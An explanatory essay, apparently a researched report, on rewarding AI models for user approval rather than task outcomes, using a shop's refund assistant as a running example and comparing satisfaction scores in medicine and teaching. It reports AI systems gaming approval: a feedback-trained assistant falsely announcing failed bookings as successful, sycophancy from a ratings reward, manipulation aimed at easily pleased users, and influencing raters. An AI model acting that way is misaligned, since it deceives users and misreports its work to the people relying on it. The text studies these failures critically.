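# When an AI's objective includes user approval of the AI itself

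## What it means to reward an AI for being liked

AI developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by scoring what the models write and adjusting them so that high-scoring output becomes more common. The score can depend on whether the model did the task, but also on how people reacted, such as by giving a thumbs-up or a rating, voting for one answer over another, or returning the next day. Being liked then becomes part of the training objective, and people can like a system for reasons that have little to do with how it helped them.

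Suppose a shop uses a language model as its support assistant. A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The assistant looks up the order, calls the shop's refund function and tells her that the refund is on its way. The shop then asks her to rate the chat from 1 to 5, and she picks 5.

The shop could score this chat in at least three ways. It could check its payment records a week later and give 1 point if the $40 reached her card and 0 if it did not. It could use her rating of 5. Or it could check whether she opens the assistant again within the month. These scores can disagree. If the refund function returned an error and the assistant overlooked it, the payment check gives 0 but the rating stays at 5, because she gave it before she could know the refund had failed. Her return visit may also count in the assistant's favour, although she will be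 coming back to ask about the missing money.

The payment check is an outcome reward, a training score that depends on whether the system did the task well, regardless of who is pleased. The rating and the return visit are approval rewards, which depend on how users react to the AI or its answers. Companies measure retention by checking whether a user is still active after a set period, and engagement by counting messages, minutes or visits.

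*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests support agents in much the same way as the payment check. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and asks about two amounts of money. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct end state and looks for both amounts in the agent's messages. The agent gets 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Sometimes the correct result is one the customer did not want, as when airline policy forbids changing a cheap ticket and the agent has to refuse. Outcome rewards have gaps too. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could score 1 even if it broke the shop's policy by issuing a return the customer never confirmed.

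### Why a rating is a mixture

A customer who gets her refund has a good reason to give a 5, so her rating carries some information about the outcome. How much has to be measured, and the evidence looks contradictory at first.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 transcripts of retail and airline support chats without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The readers rated 40 of the chats as satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed in 23 of those. That is a failure rate of 57.5 per cent, against 57.3 per cent in the whole sample. A good rating therefore did not indicate success, and neither did the readers' judgement of whether they would come back. The test was harsh because the customers were simulated, the sample included agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired, and the readers had no money at stake.

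Ratings from real customers look more informative. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a language model read support transcripts from a consumer-goods firm and estimate how satisfied each customer was with the outcome. The estimates correlated at 0.64 with the customers' own ratings (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). But the model judged the outcome from the transcript, which is roughly what the customer could see, and not from the firm's records. So the two findings can both be right, because ratings may reflect how the outcome looks in the chat and be a poor guide to failures that aren't visible there.

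*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test in which simulated users judge agents that operate websites for them, found that ratings tracked success more closely after users had checked the result. When one successful task and one failed task were chosen at random, users' ratings at delivery favoured the successful one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After users had checked the result, the figure was 76 per cent. A shop that asked for ratings a week after a chat would still be collecting approval, but the ratings would better reflect the outcome.

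Some of the gap would remain even then, because customers rate things other than the outcome. Hong and Potteiger read the transcripts of 44 chats in which the customer's rating was at least two points above the language model's estimate. In 29 of them, the problem was unresolved when the chat ended. One customer reported that only one item of her order had come. The assistant could not fix this but took down the details, and she gave it a 5. She was rating how the assistant had treated her, which is reasonable, but such a rating is a poor measure of whether the rest of her order arrived.

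### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of the kinds of output that scored well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, scores them, and then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

A score is high or low only in comparison with other scores. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times. The method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive result and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. They trained two small models this way on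 retail support tasks, scoring them on task success. With a simulated customer who explained everything clearly, the larger model's completion rate on test tasks rose from 46.7 per cent to 53.9 per cent, while the smaller model did not improve.

Suppose the refund function fails on the first try, and the model produces three different chats about the kettle. The figures below are invented. Each push is a score minus the average of its column.

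| What the assistant does | Refund arrived | Rating | Push from refund score | Push from rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots the error, tries again, succeeds; slow and curt | 1 | 4 | +0.67 | 0 |
| Overlooks the error and warmly announces the refund | 0 | 5 | −0.33 | +1 |
| Reports the error and passes the case to a colleague | 0 | 3 | −0.33 | −1 |

Training on the rating pushes the model towards the false announcement and away from the honest report, but doesn't push it towards the chat that returned the money. Training on the refund score does push it towards that chat. But the honest report and the false announcement get the same refund score, so this training doesn't encourage the model to admit an error rather than hide it.

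Training requires far more answers than customers could rate, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would score an answer and use its prediction as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally train the language model through reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers.

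The usual kind of reward model is a preference model, trained on which of two answers people preferred. It gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers stands for the probability that a person would choose the one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two chats with equal numbers are equally likely to be preferred, while a chat with a lead of 2 has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the numbers until they fit the choices that people made. It does not take the shop's finances into account, so if customers tended to prefer chats that ended with a cheerful promise of a refund, the preference model will assign high numbers to cheerful promises. Developers can also train a reward model on whether answers were correct, so using a reward model does not by itself mean rewarding approval.

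### Annotators and users

Reward models have mostly been trained on the preferences of paid annotators. The annotators compare answers using long written instructions, agreed between the developer and a data vendor, that set out priorities and cover awkward cases. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000 for data delivered over some weeks. An annotator can take the time to check a claim, and can follow a rule such as "prefer the correct answer even if it is blunt". Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow the rules or fall back on their own tastes. He also reports a suggestion, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that the person who writes a request should perhaps not pick the better answer. That person may already have an opinion and favor the answer that agrees with it.

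Users write their own requests, which is both a strength and a weakness when they judge the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators working from guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. That seems right, though incomplete, since only the customer knows whether she wanted a refund or a new kettle.

The customer may also give a 1 because she is unhappy with the kettle, even if the agent served her well. In 4.8 per cent of the sessions that Hong and Potteiger examined, the language model estimated that the agent had handled the chat well but the product had disappointed the customer. She also sees only the agent's messages, not its call to the refund function or the error code that came back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*,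 trained a booking assistant on feedback from simulated users who couldn't see its tool calls either, and found that it came to report successful bookings after the booking tool had failed.

The user's messages may show that she is anxious, trusting, or already sure who is to blame, and a model can fit its reply to any of that. Annotators who compare two answers to a stranger's request reveal much less about themselves.

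### Why companies collect approval anyway

Williams and colleagues list three attractions of user feedback: it costs the provider nothing, it fits the commercial interest in satisfied and frequent users, and it could produce assistants that suit each person. Feedback is also plentiful, but only because the services are so large. Users of Meta's chatbot attached a heart emoji to only about 0.1 per cent of messages, yet this was enough for Han and colleagues to assemble a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Even when there is a lot of feedback, the users who give it may not be typical. In Hong and Potteiger's data, only about six per cent of sessions ended with a rating, and by the language model's estimate, the customers who gave one were happier than the rest, at 3.62 against 2.91 out of 5.

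Feedback is often informative as well. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise answers that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it; for a small model the figures were 53 and 26. An automated judge did the scoring and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The study's filter also classed about half of the feedback as personal. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan has given useful information about only that meal. A rating of 2 out of 5 also lacks the explanation that a typed complaint gives. Even so, OpenAI reports that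 a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Other evidence for the value of approval signals is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But continued use is itself an approval signal, so the finding doesn't show whether users who gave more hearts got better help.

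Developers seldom rely on approval alone. OpenAI says its criteria include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and production systems differ in how they combine such criteria. A model's behaviour depends on how much of the total score it can gain through approval, and on how it can win that approval.

### The ways to a higher score

For the support assistant there are roughly six.

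- It can do better work: find the order quickly, notice the failed payment, get the $40 back.
- It can flatter, telling the customer that she has explained the problem brilliantly and has every right to be furious; the usual term is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the merits warrant.
- It can look better than it is, by announcing a refund it has not confirmed or presenting a routine step as a special favour.
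- It can belittle the alternatives, for instance with a warning that the staff on the telephone line tend to get refunds wrong.
- It can hold her attention with further questions and small talk once the refund has gone through, which raises any score built on messages or visits.
- It can change or select the rater: lower her expectations before the rating box appears, ask for ratings only after chats that went well, or treat customers who seem easy to please differently from the rest.

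Of the ways to raise the rating, only better work also raises the refund score. The others are not always bad service, since a customer with a broken kettle may well want some sympathy. They become reward hacking when they raise the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure, and feedback gaming when the score is a person's feedback and the system gets it by influencing or misleading that person. How much effort they draw away from the refund depends largely on how little effort they take by comparison, and formal models describe this trade-off exactly.

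Training can produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't want to be liked. A language model's replies vary at random. Among thousands of replies about a failed refund, a few will happen to gloss over the failure. Those few will get better ratings, and training will make such replies more common. Williams and colleagues started with a model that behaved almost entirely well in their test settings, and their method relied only on this random variation. Harmful replies that pleased the simulated users still became established within a few rounds of training. A trained model might also come to reason about its raters, but the behaviour can appear without that.

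A behaviour that fits the incentive may still have another cause. An assistant that wrongly announces a refund may have misread the error message, or may be repeating a phrase that human support staff often used in its training text. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made it markedly more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is an obvious possible cause, but it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change may have contributed and that the ratings reward had probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no comparison with a version that lacked only that reward.

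Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted heart reactions (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and randomly assigned users to them. Differences in behaviour between the versions can therefore be attributed to the approval reward.

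## Why a reward for approval pulls effort away from the task

An assistant that can raise its rating either by fixing a user's refund or by making a good impression will probably do some of each. Economists have studied the same problem in employees. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect whatever the tests leave out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general model of jobs in which a worker divides attention among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. The model also covers measures that a worker can raise by doing something the employer never wanted, such as manipulating the accounts. An assistant's rating is such a measure if the assistant can raise it by charming the user.

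### Two kinds of effort

Let t be the effort that goes into the task and m the effort that goes into the impression. The customer's rating is a·t + b·m, so a and b are the points that a unit of each effort earns. Effort also has a cost:

cost = (t² + m²)/2 + g·t·m

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort add more to the cost than the last. When g is positive, the final term makes the two efforts compete, because more of one raises the cost of the other. A language model doesn't get tired, so "cost" here stands for limits such as the number of words and tool calls that fit into a chat.

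Suppose that training settles on the efforts that make the rating minus the cost as large as possible. At that point, a little more of either effort would add exactly as much to the cost as to the rating:

a = t + g·m

b = m + g·t

The second equation gives m = b − g·t. Putting that into the first gives

t = (a − g·b)/(1 − g²)

and, by the same steps, m = (b − g·a)/(1 − g²). These formulas hold while both efforts are positive. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are:

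| Points per unit of impression effort (b) | Task effort (t) | Impression effort (m) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Up to b = 0.5, charm would lower the assistant's net reward, so the assistant does only the task. Beyond that, task effort falls steadily, reaching zero in the row with the highest rating. (Part of the rise in the rating reflects the larger b.) Effort shifts away from the task because charm now brings more reward, even though customers value the refund just as much in every row, since a is always 1.

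All of this depends on g. If g is 0, t equals a whatever the value of b, so the assistant adds charm without putting less effort into the task. If g is negative, each kind of effort makes the other easier, and with g = −0.5 and b = 1, task effort rises to 2. That could happen if customers liked clear explanations of what went wrong, because the assistant would have to find the fault to explain it. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that teachers' pay should depend more on test results if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, and less if the two compete for time. How strongly task and impression compete in a real assistant is an empirical question.

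Even when seeking approval competes with the task for effort, an approval reward can be better than no reward. At b = 1, it yields a task effort of 0.67, compared with 1 under a pure outcome reward and zero under no reward. Doubling both a and b would double the task effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom are more pessimistic in one important case, because they assume that people do some work without a bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the two kinds of effort are interchangeable to the contractor, the best contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into it. A language model that already does competent work before anyone trains it on ratings is in a similar position, because the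 training could make that work worse.

Wang and Huang (2026) extend this argument to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unevaluated aspects than the developer would choose, and typically puts in less. Sycophancy is one of their examples. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing them, and the agent puts too much effort into doing so.

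Wang and Huang call this outcome inevitable because no evaluation can cover everything. I think "inevitable" is too strong, because their proof applies only to scores that give some aspects no weight at all.

A single number can give many aspects their proper weight. The payment check, for example, reflects every step the $40 depends on without inspecting any of them. The same objection applies to the paper's second theorem, which holds that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. The theorem's reason is that pairs of tools multiply faster than evaluators can check them (ten tools make 45 pairs), but an evaluator who can check the end result doesn't need to check every pair.

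### Keeping the best-scored answer

The effort model treats the assistant as if it weighed effort against points. Actual training is a cruder process that samples answers and reinforces those that score well. The simplest version is best-of-N, in which a program draws N answers to the same request and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Let the score S be the sum of quality Q and appeal A, where appeal is everything that affects the score without improving the work. Across answers, Q and A each follow a bell curve with mean zero, and Q has a standard deviation of 1. We want to find the average quality of the answer with the highest score.

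The winner's expected score is e(N)·SD(S), where e(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. For 16 draws it is about 1.77. The next step is to ask how much quality a given score implies. For variables of this kind, an answer with score s has an expected quality of s·Cov(Q,S)/Var(S), where the covariance Cov(Q,S) measures how far quality and score move together. Multiplying the two gives

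expected quality of the winner = e(N)·Cov(Q,S)/SD(S)

If appeal has the same standard deviation as quality and is independent of it, the covariance is 1 and SD(S) is √2, so the winner's expected quality is 1.77/1.41 = 1.25. If appeal's standard deviation is twice that of quality, SD(S) is √5 and the winner's expected quality falls to 0.79. If appeal also has a correlation of −0.6 with quality, perhaps because honest replies tend to be unwelcome, the covariance becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, SD(S) is √2.6, and the winner's expected quality is −0.22.

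| Appeal | Quality, best of 16 | Appeal, best of 16 | Quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As variable as quality, independent | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Twice as variable, independent | 0.79 | 3.16 | 1.45 |
| Twice as variable, correlation −0.6 | −0.22 | 3.07 | −0.40 |

An answer picked at random has an expected quality of 0, so in the last case the shop would do better to ignore the ratings. In the other two cases the ratings help, although less than the score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

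Selection lowers quality exactly when Cov(Q,S) is negative, which requires the correlation between quality and appeal to be below −SD(Q)/SD(A). If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality, the threshold is −0.5. If appeal varies no more than quality does, selection cannot lower quality, whatever the correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same condition for bell-curve variables in the limit of very strong selection. So approval remains a useful guide to quality unless answers differ mainly in how pleasing they are and the more pleasing ones tend to be worse.

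The formula is equivalent to e(N) times the correlation between score and quality. Hong and Potteiger found a correlation of 0.64 between real ratings and estimated satisfaction with the outcome, which would give a gain of 1.13 from 16 answers. The near-zero relationship in *GAUGE* would give almost none. But both findings come from comparing different chats, some of which were easier to resolve than others. Selection involves comparing several answers to one request, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

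### Why the curve can turn down

People often describe such failures as examples of Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

The bell-curve model supports only part of this. In the model, more selection either steadily raises quality or steadily lowers it, depending on the sign of the covariance. In experiments, however, quality often improves at first and then gets worse.

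The classic demonstration is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and watched the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. For best-of-N, a simple formula described the gold score:

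R = d·(α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it remained accurate. The formula for reinforcement learning was similar, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak.

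Gao and colleagues explain the decline using four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The regressional kind is the winner's curse from the first two rows of the table. The extremal kind arises when optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For instance, longer answers may be better within the usual range, but a reward model may keep raising the score for length far beyond it. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main reason for the decline. In the causal kind, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Successful refunds may tend to end with a cheerful message, for example, but adding one to a failed refund doesn't return the money. They thought the models they tested were not capable of the adversarial kind, in which a model actively manipulates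 the measure.

Whether optimising a reward improves quality also depends on how rare its extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the reward are independent of quality and light-tailed (huge errors are extremely rare), strong optimisation can still raise quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in quality, even while staying close to the original model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide, and adds that when the errors have thicker tails than quality does, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models appeared light-tailed, but doubted that the errors were independent of quality. They also note that a bounded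 reward rules out the catastrophic heavy-tailed case. A rating from 1 to 5 is bounded, but counts of messages or minutes have no obvious ceiling, so rewarding engagement calls for more caution than rewarding ratings.

Later work has found the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as best-of-N chose from more answers, and penalising unfamiliar answers removed the fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that too much training on a flawed score eventually lowers quality.

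An inaccurate reward isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers perfectly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-N, and under some conditions on the reward, expected quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as N grows. Which of these occurs depends on how quality varies with the score, so a developer has to measure it.

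Better feedback postpones the decline, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per request. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that developers should let a model drift from its starting point only in proportion to log M. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty on drifting.

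The form of the feedback also matters, and thumbs and stars are numerical scores without comments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Fresh scores repaired it, but it broke down again just as fast. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

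These experiments leave out a large part of the problem with approval, because they measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates, and treat the judge as right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture people choosing answers that only appear to be what they wanted. A reward model that predicted every customer's rating perfectly would still reward the AI for falsely announcing a refund, and collecting more ratings wouldn't change that.

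### Influencing the source of the reward

Unlike the fixed judge considered so far, a customer can be influenced, because the assistant talks to her before she rates it. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. An assistant's messages can affect a customer's mood and expectations, which affect her rating. Influencing her can therefore meet both conditions, whether or not the money arrives.

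The paper's running example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Special tiles set how many points each object earns, and the agent can change these settings by walking over the tiles. To collect the most points, the agent first makes rocks and diamonds both worth a point, then pushes them all into the goal area, even though it was meant to leave the rocks out.

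Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for influencing the reward process, as distinct from exploiting a badly designed reward without changing it. For example, an AI that writes long answers because a reward model overrates length is exploiting the reward, while one that lowers a customer's expectations just before the rating box appears is closer to tampering. They mention, as a hypothesis, that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to generate more likes.

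The argument has acknowledged limits. A causal diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but a path from action to reward shows only that an incentive may exist. Such goals are also expected to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. An incentive describes which behaviour would score highest, but training may never find that behaviour.

For one thing, the AI needs somebody to influence. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts in the same environment that produces its rewards. In much training, however, a language model's outputs are scored only by a finished reward model, so they can't change the judgements people have already given. The language model can exploit the reward model's errors and repeat tactics that worked on the people in the data, but it can't discover new ways to influence people. It can do so again when the developer releases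 it, collects fresh ratings and trains on them.

For training to reinforce a tactic, the model must also happen to try it. Suppose one reply in a thousand raises the customer's rating by lowering her expectations. A thousand chats would then have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such reply. A scheme of ten steps, each with a one in ten chance of occurring, would appear on average once in ten billion chats, unless the early steps were rewarded on their own. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to find a single effective sentence than a long plan. Williams and colleagues, whose models learned harmful tactics from random variation alone, expected manipulation to become more effective with methods that explore better.

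If a tactic raises ratings from 2 customers in 100 by a point but lowers ratings from the rest by a tenth of a point, using it on everyone lowers the average, so training discourages it. But if customers' messages reveal who the two are, the model can learn to use the tactic only on them, as happened in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations.

Finally, a score can reinforce a message only if training credits the message with that score. If training credits the whole conversation, a rating at the end of a chat can reinforce anything said earlier in it. Training can reinforce a remark for making the customer more generous next month only if next month's rating also counts towards the earlier chat. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments were only one or two turns long, so they tested influence that takes effect quickly. A retention reward covers a longer period and could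 reinforce slower influence. But a customer may return three weeks later for many reasons, so training would need data from a great many customers to isolate the effect of any one message.

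## What satisfaction scores have done in medicine, teaching and service work

Hospitals, universities and online marketplaces judged people by ratings long before anyone trained a language model on ratings, so their experience offers a check on the theory. Most researchers have studied whether ratings miss results that matter, which requires only comparing ratings with outcomes. It is harder to establish whether rewarding people for ratings makes their work worse, because that requires comparing similar people with and without the reward.

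### Satisfied patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The study compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic diseases, self-reported health and earlier use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients' care cost 8.8 per cent more, and their odds of a hospital admission were 12 per cent higher. Over an average of 3.9 years, their risk of death was 26 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval, 5 to 53 per cent).

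Fenton and colleagues suggest that pleasing patients can mean overtreating them. Patients often ask for tests and drugs of little benefit, doctors often agree, and patients whose doctors agree tend to be more satisfied. Patients can tell whether their doctor listened, but they usually can't tell whether they needed a scan, and they answer the survey before most of the consequences could appear.

There are reasons to doubt the figure for deaths. Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in the forum thread *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, found it worrying that the excess in deaths was so much larger than the excess in hospital admissions. If overtreatment were killing satisfied patients, there should be a large difference in treatment too. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) also suggests methodological reasons for the result.

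Satisfied patients may have died more often because sick people rely more on their doctors and are more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues reply that the satisfied patients reported better health than less satisfied patients, and that the excess in deaths rose to 44 per cent when they left out patients with poor health and several diseases. But reported health is also an opinion. A cheerful person may rate both her doctor and her own health generously, so a satisfied patient who describes her health as good may be sicker than a dissatisfied patient who says the same. Adjusting for reported health would then make satisfaction look more dangerous than it is.

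The link with spending is easier to believe. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* also found this link among 10,157 adults in a later round of the same survey, although more satisfied patients also tended to have better physical and mental health. Higher spending is not necessarily wasteful.

The answers came from a national research survey, not a scheme for paying doctors, so they don't test the effect of rewarding approval. Fenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that is more relevant. Doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain, which the paper classes as discretionary. The theory predicts this, though doctors under such pay schemes may differ from other doctors in other ways.

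Comparisons of hospitals are more favourable to satisfaction scores. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes work by Tsai and colleagues on major surgery. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction, mostly because of lower costs after discharge and fewer readmissions. *Elements of patient satisfaction* summarises a study by Boulding and colleagues that linked higher satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days.

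These findings are compatible with overtreatment. A patient can tell whether anyone explained how to take her tablets at home, and a good explanation both pleases her and helps keep her out of hospital. In the effort model's terms, the task and the impression reinforce each other here, but they compete when she asks for a scan she doesn't need. Satisfaction may therefore be a fair guide to how well a hospital is run, but not to whether a doctor should have refused a request.

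### The pain questions

The dispute over painkillers did involve a reward. US hospitals survey patients with a standard questionnaire, HCAHPS, starting between 2 and 42 days after discharge. It used to ask how often the patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. Hospitals' pain scores became public in 2008 and began to affect their payments in 2012, according to *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The survey as a whole made up 30 per cent of a hospital's score in the payment programme in 2014, according to slides from UCLA.

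Critics feared that doctors would prescribe opioids to get better answers on patient surveys. A patient in pain notices relief at once, but when she fills in the survey she may not know whether the prescription will leave her dependent. In April 2016, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing argued that the survey's pain questions encouraged "aggressive opioid use", as Gregory reports in *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. That November, CMS (2016) announced that it would remove the pain questions from the payment formula, though it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect".

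Later research mostly agreed with CMS about the evidence. *No correlation between HCAHPS pain scores, opioid prescribing rates, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a comparison of 47 Michigan hospitals by Jay Lee and colleagues, who sorted the hospitals by the amount of opioids that surgery patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge. In the nine hospitals with the lowest amounts, 69.5 per cent of patients said their pain was always well controlled, against 69.1 per cent in the nine with the highest (AJMC, *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery*). *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found no change in satisfaction after a hospital cut its prescribing, but only 25 of the study's 113 patients had surgery after the cut.

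The Michigan comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, but the researchers counted drugs patients obtained after going home. Hospitals also differ in how much pain their patients are in, which could hide a benefit from prescribing.

It also leaves open whether the payment rule changed how doctors prescribed, because a doctor who wrongly believes that opioids raise scores may still prescribe more. Neither study compared prescribing with and without the rule, so the charge against the pain questions has been neither proven nor disproven.

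CMS replaced the old questions with one about how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and another about how often staff talked with them about how to treat it. Patients can answer both from what they saw and heard. In a trial with 51 hospitals, patients who answered the new questions favorably also tended to answer the old ones favorably, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.46. Fierce Healthcare reported in *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* that the agency later proposed dropping the new questions too, because some people thought they might still put pressure on staff to prescribe.

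### Student ratings and later courses

Students usually choose their professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students to professors at random. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the academy's records on 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 and concentrated on introductory calculus. Every section had the same syllabus and exam. The professors divided the marking by question, with one marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so no professor could be lenient with their own class.

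Every student then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics and engineering, so Carrell and West could measure how much each calculus professor added to students' results both in calculus and in the courses that built on it. They ranked the professors on both measures and on students' ratings of how well the professor had helped them learn. The ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with results in calculus and −0.31 with results in the later courses. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

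The professors students liked did help them pass calculus, so students were rewarding more than charm. But they had no way of knowing how well they would cope with engineering a year later. The calculus exam didn't show this either, since professors whose students did well on it tended to have students who did worse afterwards. Rewarding a measured outcome, such as an exam result, can also mislead if it is measured before the outcome that matters.

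Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All professors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones, whose students did better in calculus and worse later, may have kept more closely to what it covered. The effects are small. Replacing an average calculus professor with one a standard deviation better raised students' results by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, in calculus or later. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Carrell and West claim only that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement for all subjects together, so the negative correlation may not extend far beyond calculus.

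Many American universities use student ratings in promotion and tenure decisions. The Academy's data show what such a university would be rewarding, but they don't show whether any professor taught differently to get better ratings.

### Rating inflation, coaching and selective surveys

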